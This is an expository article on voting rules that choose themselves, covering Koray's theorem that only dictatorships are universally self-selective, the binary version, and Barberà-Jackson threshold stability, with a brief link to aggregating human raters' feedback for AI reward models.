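# Voting rules that choose themselves, and who may choose how AI feedback is combined

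## What it means to use a voting rule to choose a voting rule

Voting theory, or social choice theory, is the study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. One of its oldest findings is that different counting methods can produce different winners from the same ballots, so people who disagree about an outcome have reason to disagree about the method too. They can vote on the method, but that vote also needs a method, and the natural candidate is the one the group already uses. In *Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems* (2000), Semih Koray, an economist at Bilkent University in Ankara, set out a formal test of whether that method would win. A method is self-selective if it wins when the group uses it to choose among methods.

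Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, retells an old dispute of this kind from the Roman Senate. The Senate had to decide what to do with a dead consul's freedmen, whom some suspected of killing him. Some senators wanted to acquit them, others to banish them and others to execute them. Custom called for a vote on guilt and then a vote on the punishment, which would have ended in banishment. Pliny, who chaired the session and favoured acquittal, demanded a single vote on all three options because acquittal had the largest block of supporters, about a third of the house.

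When modern states vote on a voting rule, they usually hold a referendum between the current rule and one alternative. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) describes three cases. Swiss voters replaced a three-round majority system with proportional representation in 1918, with 66.8% of the vote. New Zealanders replaced first-past-the-post with a mixed-member proportional system in 1993, with 53.6%, and British voters kept first-past-the-post in 2011, with 67.9%. *And the loser is... Plurality Voting* (Laslier, 2011) reports a vote among specialists. At a 2010 workshop in Normandy, 22 voting theorists used approval voting to choose among 18 rules for electing a town's mayor. Under approval voting, each voter approves as many options as he or she likes, and the option with the most approvals wins. Approval voting itself won, with 15 approvals. The participants had not voted on which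 rule to use for the count; one of them suggested approval voting, and no one proposed another.

The same question arises in training AI language models. Developers ask people, known as raters, to judge or compare a model's outputs. They then fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgments so that it can score new outputs, and adjust the language model until its outputs score well. Raters disagree about what makes a good answer, so somebody has to decide how to combine their judgments, and that decision affects how the finished model behaves. If the raters or the public voted on how to combine the judgments, they would need a rule for that vote.

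### Ballots, rules and their properties

A group of nineteen voters with four alternatives is enough to show most of the basic ideas. Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, use one with these rankings:

| Number of voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | c | b | d |
| 4 | b | a | c | d |
| 5 | c | a | b | d |
| 6 | d | b | a | c |

A *profile* is a list of every voter's ranking of the alternatives. A *voting rule*, or social choice function, takes any profile over any finite number of alternatives and returns one winner. When theorists say that a rule "chooses" an alternative, they mean only that the alternative wins when the votes are counted by that rule.

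*Plurality* elects the option that the most voters rank first. Here d has six first places, c has five, and a and b have four each, so d wins, although thirteen of the nineteen voters rank it last.

*Plurality with runoff* starts from the same count. If one alternative has more than half of the first places, it wins. Otherwise the two leaders go into a second round decided by simple majority. Here the leaders are d and c. The eight voters whose favourites have dropped out all rank c above d, so c wins 13 to 6.

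Under the *Borda rule*, each voter gives an alternative one point for every alternative ranked below it. With four alternatives, a first place earns three points, a second place two, a third place one and a last place none. Alternative a scores 4×3 + 4×2 + 5×2 + 6×1 = 36 points, while b, c and d score 33, 27 and 18, so a wins.

The remaining alternative, b, wins if the voters compare the alternatives two at a time. It beats a by 10 to 9, c by 10 to 9 and d by 13 to 6. An alternative that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote is a *Condorcet winner*, and a rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one is *Condorcet-consistent*. There may be no Condorcet winner. If three voters rank the alternatives a b c, b c a and c a b, then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one. Condorcet-consistent rules differ in how they handle such cycles. The Copeland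 rule scores each alternative by the number of alternatives it beats minus the number that beat it, and chooses the one with the highest score.

Four well-known rules thus give four different winners on identical ballots. To compare rules, theorists list properties that a rule may have or lack:

- A rule is *neutral* if it treats all alternatives alike, whatever their names. If all nineteen voters swapped a and d on their ballots, the plurality winner would change from d to a.
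- It is *anonymous* if it treats all voters alike, whoever they are. Two voters can trade ballots without changing any Borda total.
- It is *unanimous* if it chooses an alternative whenever every voter ranks it first. A rule that always chose the last choice of one fixed voter would fail here, since it could never choose an alternative that everybody puts on top.
- A *dictatorial* rule always chooses the favourite of one fixed voter. With one of the first four voters as dictator, the winner above is a, whatever the other eighteen write down.
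- An alternative, as opposed to a rule, is *efficient* (or Pareto optimal) if there is no other alternative that every voter prefers to it. Suppose that a fifth alternative, e, stood directly below b on all nineteen ballots. It would be inefficient, because everyone would rather have b.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* means, for rules with a single winner, that the winner stays the same when losing alternatives drop out. Plurality lacks this property. Take the losers a and b off the ballot, and c defeats the former winner d by 13 to 6.

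Grossi notes that when two voters disagree about two alternatives, no rule that is both neutral and anonymous can select a single winner. Any rule that must return one winner therefore needs a way to break ties. Breaking them alphabetically violates neutrality. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* keeps neutrality but gives up anonymity by letting a fixed voter's favourite win ties. The example above with nineteen voters has no ties.

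### Two limits on voting rules

Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1950 is about methods that return a full collective ranking instead of a single winner. It imposes two conditions. If every voter ranks x above y, the collective ranking must do so too. And the collective order of x and y must depend only on how the voters order x and y, so nobody can reverse it by moving a third alternative up or down. This second condition is the original form of independence of irrelevant alternatives; the version about dropping losers is a closely related condition suited to rules with one winner. With three or more alternatives, only a dictatorship meets Arrow's two conditions, meaning that the collective ranking always copies the ranking of one fixed voter.

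The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, shows that any voting rule under which at least three alternatives can win is either dictatorial or manipulable. A rule is manipulable if, at some profile, a voter can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking. Grossi gives an example with three voters who rank a b c, b a c and c b a. They use plurality, with ties going to the alphabetically first alternative. If all three vote honestly, they produce a three-way tie and a wins. But if the third voter, who likes a least, falsely ranks b first, b wins by two votes to one.

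Koray put the Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems into his title because a similar result holds when people vote on which voting rule to use. Among neutral and unanimous rules, only the dictatorial ones choose themselves in every situation.

### From rankings of outcomes to rankings of rules

To use a voting rule to choose among voting rules, one needs to know how the voters rank those rules. The voters haven't been asked this, so Koray derived the answer from their rankings of the alternatives. Each voter prefers the rule that would choose the alternative he or she likes better, given everyone's current rankings.

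The Senate quarrel illustrates the idea with two rules. Grossi puts the blocs at 102 senators for acquittal, 101 for banishment and 100 for execution. Pliny's plurality vote leads to acquittal if everyone votes honestly, and the customary procedure leads to banishment. The 102 who wanted acquittal prefer plurality. The other 201, including those who wanted an execution, rank banishment above acquittal, so they prefer the customary procedure, which would have won a majority vote between the two.

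In symbols, let $R$ be the profile, $R_i$ the ranking of voter $i$, and $\mathcal{A}$ the menu of rules. Write $F(R)$ for the winner under rule $F$. Then voter $i$'s ranking of the rules, $R_i^{\mathcal{A}}$, satisfies

$$F \; R_i^{\mathcal{A}} \; G \quad \text{if and only if} \quad F(R) \; R_i \; G(R).$$

Voter $i$ ranks rule $F$ at least as high as rule $G$ exactly when $i$ ranks $F$'s winner at least as high as $G$'s winner. All the voters' rankings of the rules together form the *dual profile*. A rule is *self-selective* at a profile, relative to a given menu, if it chooses itself when applied to the dual profile.

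A voting rule used to choose among voting rules must work for any number of alternatives, because there may be two or ten rules to choose from when the original decision has four options. Neutrality also matters, because under a neutral rule the result doesn't depend on which of the candidate rules the ballot lists first.

Return to the nineteen voters. Borda chooses a, the Condorcet-consistent rule b, runoff c and plurality d. The first four voters rank the alternatives a c b d, so they rank the rules Borda, runoff, Condorcet, plurality. The same translation for everyone gives the dual profile:

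| Number of voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Borda | runoff | Condorcet | plurality |
| 4 | Condorcet | Borda | runoff | plurality |
| 5 | runoff | Borda | Condorcet | plurality |
| 6 | plurality | Condorcet | Borda | runoff |

If the group counts these ballots by each of the four rules, each rule chooses itself. Under plurality, plurality wins with six first places. Under runoff, plurality and runoff reach the second round, and runoff wins it by 13 to 6. Under Borda, the Borda rule wins with 36 points, the highest total. The Condorcet rule also wins under itself, because it beats every other rule head-to-head, Borda and runoff by 10 to 9 each and plurality by 13 to 6.

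All four rules choose themselves because they have four different winners, which cover all four alternatives. The second table is therefore the first table with Borda in place of a, Condorcet in place of b, and so on. A neutral rule gives the same result when the alternatives are renamed, so Borda, which chose a in the first table, chooses itself in the second, and the other three rules do the same. Any neutral rules, good or bad, would pass in these circumstances, so passing is not a strong endorsement of these four.

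A shorter menu breaks the correspondence, even though the voters, their preferences and the rules stay the same. Suppose the nineteen voters consider only Borda, which elects a, and the Condorcet rule, which elects b. Ten voters prefer b, and with only two options both rules amount to simple majority, so both choose the Condorcet rule and Borda rejects itself. If the menu holds only plurality and runoff, plurality rejects itself by 13 to 6.

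*Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* gives two examples with five voters and a menu of plurality and Borda. Which rule fails to choose itself depends on the profile. In the first profile, three voters rank x y z w and two rank y z w x. Plurality chooses x, with three first places, and Borda chooses y, by 12 points to 9 for x. Three voters prefer x to y, so both rules choose plurality, and Borda does not choose itself. In the second profile, two voters rank x first and the other three rank it last. Those three rank y, z and w first, respectively, and everyone who does not rank y first ranks it second. Plurality again chooses x and Borda again chooses y, but now three voters prefer y, so both rules choose Borda, and plurality does not choose itself. Neither rule has a general advantage, because on a menu of two each chooses itself only when a majority prefers its winner.

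If two rules have the same winner, every voter is indifferent between them, but a voting rule needs a strict ranking from each voter. Koray therefore breaks the ties in every possible way. Each voter may rank the tied rules in either order, independently of the other voters, and every complete set of rankings that results counts as a dual profile. A rule passes if it chooses itself in at least one dual profile.

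We can add a fifth rule to the nineteen voters' menu, the dictatorship of one of the four people who rank a first. This rule and Borda both choose a, so each voter can order the pair in two ways, which makes $2^{19}$, or 524,288, dual profiles. If everybody puts Borda above the dictatorship, Borda wins the Borda count with 55 points, and the Condorcet rule is next with 43. If everybody puts the dictatorship above Borda, the dictatorship gets the 55 points, and Borda chooses the dictatorship instead of itself. Borda still counts as self-selective here, because it only has to choose itself under one way of breaking the ties.

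A rule can pass the test without choosing itself at every dual profile. Koray and Slinko give the example of a profile at which all the rules on the menu have the same winner, as they will if the voters are unanimous and the rules are sensible. Every voter is then indifferent among the rules, so any set of rankings of the rules is a dual profile, including the one in which everybody ranks the incumbent rule last. Requiring a rule to choose itself at all of them would exclude every rule worth considering. The menu is also defined as a set, so nobody can pad it by entering the same rule several times.

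A rule is *universally self-selective* if it passes at every profile and against every finite set of neutral rivals. The failures above show that plurality and Borda are not, since failing at one profile against one rival is enough to disqualify a rule.

### What the voters know and what they care about

The construction rests on two assumptions about the voters. They know each other's rankings, and they care only about which alternative wins.

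Without knowing how the others rank the alternatives, a voter could not work out what each rule would choose. The four voters who rank b first also rank the Condorcet rule first, because b would beat both a and c by a single vote. If they were unsure how a few others ranked those alternatives, they could not tell which rule served them best. The assumption that voters know each other's rankings fits a committee that has already discussed the matter reasonably well, but it fits a national referendum less well. A country that changes its electoral law picks a rule for future elections whose candidates nobody knows yet, whereas voters in the dual profile rank rules by their results in one present decision.

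The assumption about motives is more contentious. Koray and Slinko give an example in which it has an odd effect. Two voters rank five alternatives a b c d e, and a third ranks them e b c d a. Borda chooses b, which all three rank second, while a dictatorship of the first voter chooses a. If the group votes on these two rules, both voters who rank a first support the dictatorship, so it wins two to one, even when the group counts by Borda. The second voter helps make someone else dictator because their preferences happen to match on this decision.

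Real people might refuse to rank voting rules by their immediate results. The economist Nicolas Houy assumes instead that people rank rules by the value they see in the rules themselves and ignore the immediate result. Koray and Slinko accept that this is an important point, and mention ethical objections to dictatorship as an example. They reply that voters cannot completely ignore the immediate consequences either, and they expect that a combined approach may appear in future.

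There is evidence for both kinds of motive. The theorists in Normandy could hardly have ranked rules by outcome, since their question named no candidates for mayor. The reasons they later gave Laslier concern the rules themselves. One participant wanted citizens to understand the count and take part in it, and another wanted to avoid rules under which extra support can hurt a candidate. Ordinary voters with a candidate in the race behave more as Koray assumes. During the French presidential election of 2012, researchers asked participants in a large internet study to vote under four rules and then say which they liked most. *Citizens’ preferences about voting rules* reports that people preferred the rules that helped their favourite candidate.

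*Choosing an electoral rule* (Bol, Blais and colleagues, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which 252 subjects took part in elections under plurality and approval voting, then decided which rule to use for further elections. When one rule had led to a fairer division of the payoffs, subjects' egalitarian values influenced their choice. This counts against pure self-interest, but less clearly against Koray's formula, which requires only that people rank rules by their results, whatever their reasons for preferring one result to another. Someone who wants equal payoffs for everyone can still rank rules this way. The formula cannot represent the preference of someone who rejects dictatorship even when the dictator would choose well.

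The choice between the two assumptions also affects which rules are stable. If voters care only about outcomes, a dictatorship is stable, because the dictator always gets his favourite alternative and can't gain by switching to another rule. *On the stability of procedures and constitutions in social choice theory* (2005), a thesis, drops any link between preferences over outcomes and preferences over rules, and shows that a dictatorship can then be unstable. If each of two people would rather have the other as dictator, whichever one is in charge will hand power to the other.

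## 2000: the proof that only dictatorship always chooses itself

Plurality and Borda each reject themselves at some profile. Koray proved in *Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems* that when there are three or more alternatives and voters may rank them in any strict order, a neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial. With two or more voters, a dictatorship is never anonymous, so no neutral and unanimous rule that treats all voters alike is universally self-selective.

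A dictatorship always gives the dictator her favourite outcome, so no other rule can do better for her. If she breaks ties in favour of her own rule, she ranks it first, and the dictatorship therefore chooses itself.

The other direction takes more work because it covers every neutral and unanimous rule. The proof only has to show that each non-dictatorial one fails to choose itself at one profile, against one menu. Later researchers took up the separate question of how often ordinary rules fail.

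Altuntaş (2011), in *Measuring Self-Selectivity via Generalized Condorcet Rules*, a thesis that Koray supervised, states the theorem for at least three alternatives. The result would be false with only two. Suppose an odd number of voters use a Condorcet-consistent rule to decide between x and y, and a majority prefers x. The rule then chooses x, and each rival rule chooses either x or y. The majority prefers the group's rule to any rival that chooses y. If the voters break ties in its favour, they all rank it above any rival that chooses x. The group's rule therefore beats every rival head-to-head, so it chooses itself.

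With three alternatives this argument fails, because the majorities can form a cycle. Suppose three voters rank the alternatives a b c, b c a and c a b. A rule must choose one of the three. If it chooses a, two of the three voters prefer c. Now suppose the group uses this rule to choose between the rule itself and a rival that chooses c, such as the dictatorship of the third voter. If the rule settles two-option votes by majority, it chooses the rival by two votes to one. The same thing happens if the rule chooses b, because two voters prefer a to b, and if it chooses c, because two voters prefer b to c.

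This profile disqualifies plurality, Borda, runoff and Copeland, whatever their tie-breakers, because they all reduce to simple majority when there are two options. Larger odd groups have the same problem when they split into three blocs, each smaller than half. The proof must still show that rules that don't use majority for two options, perhaps because they give some voters more weight than others, also fail unless they are dictatorial.

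### A vote on rules is a vote with some losers missing

Koray and Slinko later proved a more general version of the theorem, and the steps below follow their proof, with some shortcuts that unanimity allows. The proof starts from what happened when the nineteen voters chose between Borda, which elects a, and the Condorcet rule, which elects b. They were in effect voting on a and b with c and d off the ballot.

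For the general case, let $F$ be a universally self-selective rule that chooses $x$ at a profile $R$, and let $C$ be any set of alternatives that includes $x$. Every other alternative in $C$ has a neutral rule that chooses it at $R$, because "choose whatever voter 1 ranks third" is a neutral rule, and so is the version for any other rank. Now let the menu consist of $F$ and one such rule for each of these other alternatives.

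The menu now has exactly one rule for each alternative in $C$. No two rules have the same winner, so there are no ties to break and only one dual profile. That dual profile is the original profile with everything outside $C$ deleted and each remaining alternative renamed after the rule that chooses it. Since $F$ is universally self-selective, it chooses itself here. Since it is neutral, the renaming makes no difference, so it must also choose x from the shortened list of alternatives:

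$$F(R|_C) = F(R).$$

Here $R|_C$ is the profile that remains when only the alternatives in $C$ are on the ballot. The set $C$ can be any set that includes the winner, so the equation holds whichever losers drop out, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

*Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* shows that the converse also holds. Let $F$ be neutral and independent, and suppose that it chooses x from the full list of alternatives but, on some menu of rules, chooses a rival $G$ instead of itself. Suppose also that $G$ chooses a different alternative, y. If every rule except $F$ and $G$ is removed from the ballot, $G$ still wins by independence, which means that $F$ chooses y when only x and y are available. But $F$ chose x from the full list, so by independence it must choose x from that pair. This contradiction shows that $G$ also chooses x. Every voter is therefore indifferent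 between $F$ and $G$, so swapping the two rules on every ballot gives another permitted dual profile. By neutrality, $F$ wins there, so it passes the test.

A neutral rule therefore passes Koray's test exactly when removing losers never changes its winner. This makes failures much easier to find, because one can look for them in an ordinary election without constructing a menu of rules.

### How Borda and plurality lose to each other

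The three voters from earlier rank the options a b c d e, a b c d e and e b c d a. Borda chooses b, but when the menu is a set of voting rules that includes the dictatorship of voter 1, Borda chooses the dictatorship. The table gives the Borda scores as losers drop out.

| On the ballot | a | b | c | d | e | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e | 8 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 4 | b |
| a, b, d, e | 6 | 6 | – | 3 | 3 | tie between a and b |
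| a, b, e | 4 | 3 | – | – | 2 | a |
| a, b | 2 | 1 | – | – | – | a |

Each of the first two voters gives a one more point than b. The third voter gives b three more points than a, because he ranks c and d between them, so b leads. Nobody wants c or d to win, but each adds a point to b's lead. Without c and d, the third voter's preference for b counts for only one point, and a wins. The last row also shows the vote between Borda and the dictatorship, because that vote compares only a and b.

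The five-voter contest in which three voters rank x y z w and two rank y z w x follows the same pattern. Borda chooses y because the two voters who prefer y each give it a lead of three points over x, while the other three each give x a lead of only one. In the vote between Borda and plurality, there are only two options, so every ballot gives its favorite a lead of one point. The three voters who prefer x back plurality, which elects x, and Borda therefore chooses plurality by 3 to 2.

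In the companion profile, plurality is the rule that rejects itself. The rankings are x y w z, x y z w, y w z x, z y w x and w y z x. Plurality chooses x with two first places, because the three voters who rank x last split their first places among y, z and w. Borda chooses y, so a vote between the two rules is a vote between x and y. Those three voters all prefer y, and plurality chooses Borda by 3 to 2.

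Borda goes wrong because it measures the gap between two alternatives by counting the alternatives ranked between them, and plurality goes wrong because similar alternatives split their supporters' votes. Both faults can occur even when everyone votes honestly. A rule that passes Koray's test must avoid both.

### From independence to a single voter

An independent rule chooses a winner and also produces a collective ranking of all the alternatives, so the proof can use Arrow's theorem. The ranking places x above y if $F$ chooses x when only x and y are available.

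With most rules this procedure doesn't reliably produce a ranking. Under majority rule, for example, the three voters above would place a above b, b above c and c above a. Independence prevents such cycles. Suppose $F$ chooses x over y and y over z. When all three are on the ballot, $F$ can't choose z, because z would then have to beat y after x dropped out. It can't choose y either, because y would then have to beat x after z dropped out. So it chooses x, and x must still beat z after y drops out. By the same reasoning, the alternative that $F$ chooses from the full list is at the top of the ranking.

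The ranking meets both of Arrow's conditions. The order of x and y depends only on how the voters rank x and y, because $F$ compared them on a ballot with no other options. If every voter prefers x to y, then x is everybody's first choice on that ballot, so a unanimous rule chooses it. By Arrow's theorem, the ranking must always match one fixed voter's ranking, so $F$ always chooses that voter's favourite.

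To show why power ends up with a single person, Koray and Slinko adapt Arrow's method of looking for groups that can get their way against everybody else. Call a group *decisive* if x comes out above y whenever all its members prefer x to y and all other voters prefer y to x. Because $F$ is neutral, a group that is decisive for one pair of alternatives is decisive for every pair. If the voters split into two camps over x and y, one camp must win, so for any group, either it or the rest of the electorate is decisive, but not both.

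Take a decisive group that has more than one member but doesn't include everybody. Divide it into two parts, and give the voters these preferences:

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part of the group | a | b | c |
| Second part of the group | b | c | a |
| Everyone else | c | a | b |

The whole group prefers b to c and everyone else prefers c to b, so b ranks above c. If b also ranks above a, the second part of the group has prevailed against all other voters, so it is decisive without the first part. If a ranks above b, then a also ranks above c. Only the first part of the group prefers a to c, so the first part is decisive by itself. Either way, the group contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating the step leads to a decisive group with one member, v.

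So far v is only certain to prevail when all others oppose her. It would be strange if she could lose by gaining allies, but the proof has to exclude it. One more set of preferences does so:

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | x | z | y |
| v's allies on x against y | z | x | y |
| v's opponents on x against y | z | y | x |

Only v prefers x to z, and she is decisive, so x comes out above z. Everybody prefers z to y, so z comes out above y. Hence x comes out above y, as v and her allies wanted. Since the allies could be any group, v gets her way on every pair of alternatives, which makes her a dictator.

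The proof uses unanimity only for comparisons on which everybody agrees, but the theorem would be false without it. An *anti-dictatorship*, which always chooses the alternative that one fixed voter likes least, is also universally self-selective. That voter ranks the rule last if ties go the right way, so the rule chooses itself. A universally self-selective rule can therefore be a very bad way to make decisions. Koray and Slinko show that with three or more voters, dictatorships and anti-dictatorships are the only neutral rules that are universally self-selective.

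### The link with honest voting

Koray's paper gives several other ways to describe the rules that pass. A neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is independent and never chooses an inefficient alternative. For a unanimous rule, the second condition follows from independence. If an independent rule chose y although everyone preferred x, it would also have to choose y when only x and y were on the ballot, which a unanimous rule can't do.

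He also shows that, for these rules, universal self-selectivity is equivalent to independence plus strategy-proofness, and also to independence plus monotonicity. A rule is *strategy-proof* if it is not manipulable. It is *monotonic* if the winner stays the same whenever voters change their rankings without moving anything from below the winner to above it.

These equivalences connect the theorem to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. A rule that is neutral, unanimous and independent is dictatorial by the proof above, and a dictatorship is both strategy-proof and monotonic. The dictator has no reason to lie, and nobody else's ballot has any effect.

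A strategy-proof rule can reject itself if it violates independence. One example is the rule that chooses voter 1's favourite when the number of options is odd and voter 2's favourite when it is even. Nobody can gain by lying, since voters know how many options there are and only one person's ballot counts in each case. The rule is also neutral, unanimous and monotonic. If there are three alternatives, and voter 1 likes a best and voter 2 likes b best, the rule chooses a. When the voters use the rule to choose between itself and the dictatorship of voter 2, which would choose b, there are two options, so voter 2 decides and picks his own dictatorship.

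Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to each number of alternatives separately, so it allows a different dictator for three alternatives than for two. Koray's test doesn't, because the number of rules a group votes on will often differ from the number of alternatives. Independence links the choices from lists of different lengths.

### Why one way of breaking ties is enough

If a rule had to choose itself however ties were broken, even a dictatorship would fail, because a dictator who is indifferent between her own dictatorship and Borda may list Borda first. The test then could not distinguish dictatorships from other rules.

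The theorem is also stronger because it requires a rule to choose itself under at least one way of breaking ties, not all of them. Even with this weaker requirement, every non-dictatorial rule fails. These failures don't depend on how ties are broken, because the menus in the first step of the proof contain one rule for each alternative and so produce no ties.

But the treatment of ties does affect which rules pass on a particular menu. Şenocak (2009), in *Universally Selection-Closed Families of Social Choice Functions*, adapts an example from Koray with four voters, who rank b a c, a c b, c b a and a b c. Plurality chooses a, with two first places, and so does Borda, with 5 points against 4 for b and 3 for c. The third rule on the menu is a Condorcet-type rule, under which an alternative qualifies if it wins or ties every head-to-head vote. Both a and b qualify. The first voter picks between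 them if the number of alternatives is odd, and the second voter does if it is even. There are three alternatives, so the first voter picks b.

All four voters are indifferent between plurality and Borda, so there are $2^4 = 16$ dual profiles. In one of them, every voter ranks Borda directly above plurality. The Borda count then gives Borda 6 points, the Condorcet-type rule 4 and plurality 2, so Borda chooses itself. The Condorcet-type rule also chooses itself, because it ties with Borda and the first voter prefers it to Borda.

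If plurality is removed from the options, the other two rules have two supporters each. Borda breaks ties in favour of the third voter, who prefers the Condorcet-type rule, so Borda chooses that rule. The number of options is now even, so under the Condorcet-type rule the second voter decides. He prefers Borda, so the Condorcet-type rule chooses Borda.

In this example plurality has the same effect as a copy of a candidate, because it picks the same winner as Borda. The two are therefore next to each other on every ballot, and Borda gains points from having plurality below it. Koray and Slinko connect self-selectivity with the study of *cloning*, which means entering a near-copy of a candidate to change the result of an election. They treat withdrawal as a special case in which zero copies replace the original. In a vote on rules, then, some losers from the original vote may be missing, and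 some alternatives may appear as several clones.

### One challenger at a time

Koray's definition requires a rule to choose itself from menus of every finite size, whereas the Swiss, New Zealand and British referendums each set the current system against a single replacement. Koray's negative result might depend on this stronger requirement, and a rule that only had to face one challenger at a time might have a better chance.

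*Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules*, by Héctor Hermida-Rivera and Toygar Kerman, therefore defines a weaker property. A neutral rule is *binary self-selective* if, at every profile and against every single neutral rival, it chooses itself under at least one way of breaking ties. At a given profile, a rule can fail to choose itself against one rival but choose itself from a larger menu. In the earlier cycle of a b c, b c a and c a b, for example, all three alternatives have a Copeland score of zero. Three versions of the Copeland rule that differ only in whose favourite wins ties therefore choose a, b and c respectively. If all three versions are on the menu, the vote on rules reproduces the original cycle, and each version chooses itself through its own tie-breaker. But if the menu contains only the versions that choose a and c, the version that chooses a loses by two votes to one.

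Hermida-Rivera and Kerman prove that, over all profiles and all rivals, a neutral rule is binary self-selective if and only if it is universally self-selective. Universal self-selectivity implies binary self-selectivity because the full test includes menus of two. For the converse, suppose a rule that passes every two-rule test chooses x from some list of alternatives. For any loser y, some neutral rival chooses y, so the vote between the two rules is a vote between x and y. The rule chooses itself, so it must choose x from that pair. The rule's choice from a full list therefore also wins under that rule when paired with any one of the losers.

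Now suppose the winner changed from x to w after some losers dropped out. Because x won on the full list, x must defeat w when only those two are on the ballot. Because w won on the shorter list, w must defeat x on that same ballot. These can't both be true, so the winner doesn't change, and the rule is independent. As shown earlier, an independent and neutral rule chooses itself on menus of any size. So if voters may have any strict rankings, the only neutral and unanimous rules that pass the two-rule test are again the dictatorships.

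*Explorations on X-self selectivity* (2017), an earlier thesis from Koray's university, studied the same kind of question for independent rules. It found that, under certain conditions, a rule that passes against a small set of rivals also passes against a larger set. The 2025 result doesn't need to assume independence, because the two-rule test implies it.

The result answers the complaint about large menus, but the two-rule test is still much stricter than a referendum. A rule passes the test only if it defeats every possible challenger at every possible profile, whereas in a referendum it faces one challenger once. In 2011, British voters kept first-past-the-post, another name for plurality, in a vote between two options, where plurality and simple majority are the same. In that loose sense plurality chose itself, and it rejected itself in New Zealand in 1993. Neither result bears on the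 theorem, which requires only that a defeat be possible for some challenger at some profile.

The theorem is more informative about what could happen if the votes continued. Suppose the three voters in the cycle use the Copeland version that chooses a, and somebody proposes the version that chooses c, which wins by two votes to one. The version that chooses b then defeats that one by the same margin, and the version that chooses a defeats the version that chooses b. The group is back where it started, although nobody has changed their mind. Whoever picks each challenger and decides when the voting stops therefore controls which rule the group ends up with.

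### Rivals that no one would propose

Koray and Slinko raise a different objection to the original test. A universally self-selective rule has to choose itself even when the menu includes ridiculous rules that no society would think of using. Some of the rivals in the proof are of this kind. For example, a rule that always elects voter 1's third choice may appear on the menu because it is neutral.

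The proof needs a rival for every losing alternative, including the inefficient ones. If every voter prefers b to e, only an inefficient rule can choose e. According to Koray and Slinko, such rivals are essential to the proof of the original theorem. They would find it hard to argue against a society that excluded inefficient rules from the start, and they point out that a society may reject other rules as illegitimate.

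This is a fair criticism of the theorem as a general statement, but it does little to defend the rules people actually use. Borda and plurality can each lose to the other, and a Copeland rule can lose to another Copeland rule that differs only in its tie-breaker. All of these would still reject themselves at some profiles if the menu contained only sensible, efficient rules. Koray and Slinko found that some non-dictatorial rules always choose themselves once inefficient rivals are excluded, but these rules are less familiar.

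## 2002 to 2004: constitutions with a separate rule for amendment

People who write a constitution choose voting rules before most of the decisions it will govern have come up, so they can't rank the rules by known results, as Koray's voters do. Raters who settle on an aggregation rule before seeing any outputs would be in a similar position. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) modeled this situation to find which voting rules a group would keep if it could vote to replace them. Simple majority does much better in their model than in Koray's, especially when the constitution has a separate rule for amendments.

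### Choosing a threshold before the issues arise

Every decision in the model is between the status quo and a reform. A voting rule is a threshold $s$, the number of votes a reform needs to pass. With $n$ voters, $s = 1$ lets any single voter pass a reform, $s = n$ requires unanimity, and simple majority is the smallest whole number above $n/2$.

The group picks its threshold before anyone knows what the reform will be. Voter $i$ will favour it with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, and all the voters know all these probabilities. A voter gets a utility of 1 if the decision goes her way and 0 if it doesn't, so her expected utility is simply her chance of being on the winning side. If she favours the reform, she needs at least $s-1$ others to agree with her. If she opposes it, she needs no more than $s-1$ others to favour it. Hence

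$$U_i(s) = p_i \Pr(\text{at least } s-1 \text{ others favour it}) + (1-p_i)\Pr(\text{at most } s-1 \text{ others favour it}).$$

Now suppose the group raises the threshold from $s-1$ to $s$. This makes a difference only when exactly $s-1$ voters favour the reform, which would have passed before and now fails. Voter $i$ loses if she is one of those $s-1$ people and gains if she isn't. With $P_i(k)$ for the probability that exactly $k$ of the other voters favour the reform, the change in her utility is

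$$U_i(s) - U_i(s-1) = (1-p_i)\,P_i(s-1) - p_i\,P_i(s-2).$$

She therefore wants the higher threshold if, when exactly $s-1$ people favour the reform, she is probably not one of them. The more supporters a reform has, the more likely she is to be one of them, so raising the threshold helps her up to some point and hurts her beyond it. Her preferences are therefore *single-peaked*, meaning she has a favourite threshold and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. Her peak is the smallest number of supporters that would make her more likely than not to be one of them. W. W. Badger proved in 1972 that preferences in this model always have this shape.

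The threshold a voter wants depends on how that voter compares with the rest of the group. Even five very conservative voters, each with a 1% chance of favouring any reform, all want a threshold of three, which is simple majority. If exactly three of them favour a reform, each voter has a 3 in 5 chance of being one of the three, compared with 2 in 5 if only two favour it.

### Stable and unstable thresholds

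A threshold $s$ is *self-stable* if, for every other threshold, fewer than $s$ voters strictly prefer that threshold to $s$. No proposal to replace $s$ can then get the $s$ votes it needs.

Barberà and Jackson give an example with ten voters. Four are conservatives, who favour a reform with probability 0.01, and six are reformers, who favour it with probability 0.99. If exactly three people favour a reform, they are almost certainly all reformers, and each reformer has slightly less than an even chance of being one of them. With four supporters the chance is nearly two in three, so the reformers' peak is four. If exactly seven people favour a reform, they are probably the six reformers and one conservative, so each conservative has about a one in four chance of being among them. With eight supporters the chance rises to slightly more than half, so the conservatives' peak is eight.

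Everyone prefers four to anything lower and eight to anything higher. At a threshold of four, the four conservatives have enough votes to raise it. At five or six, the six reformers have enough votes to lower it to four, so simple majority, which is six here, is not self-stable. At seven or eight, neither group is large enough to change the threshold, so seven and eight are the self-stable thresholds.

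In their second example no threshold is self-stable. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each favour a reform with probability 1/2, voter 4 with probability 3/8 and voter 5 with probability 3/16. The formula above gives these expected utilities:

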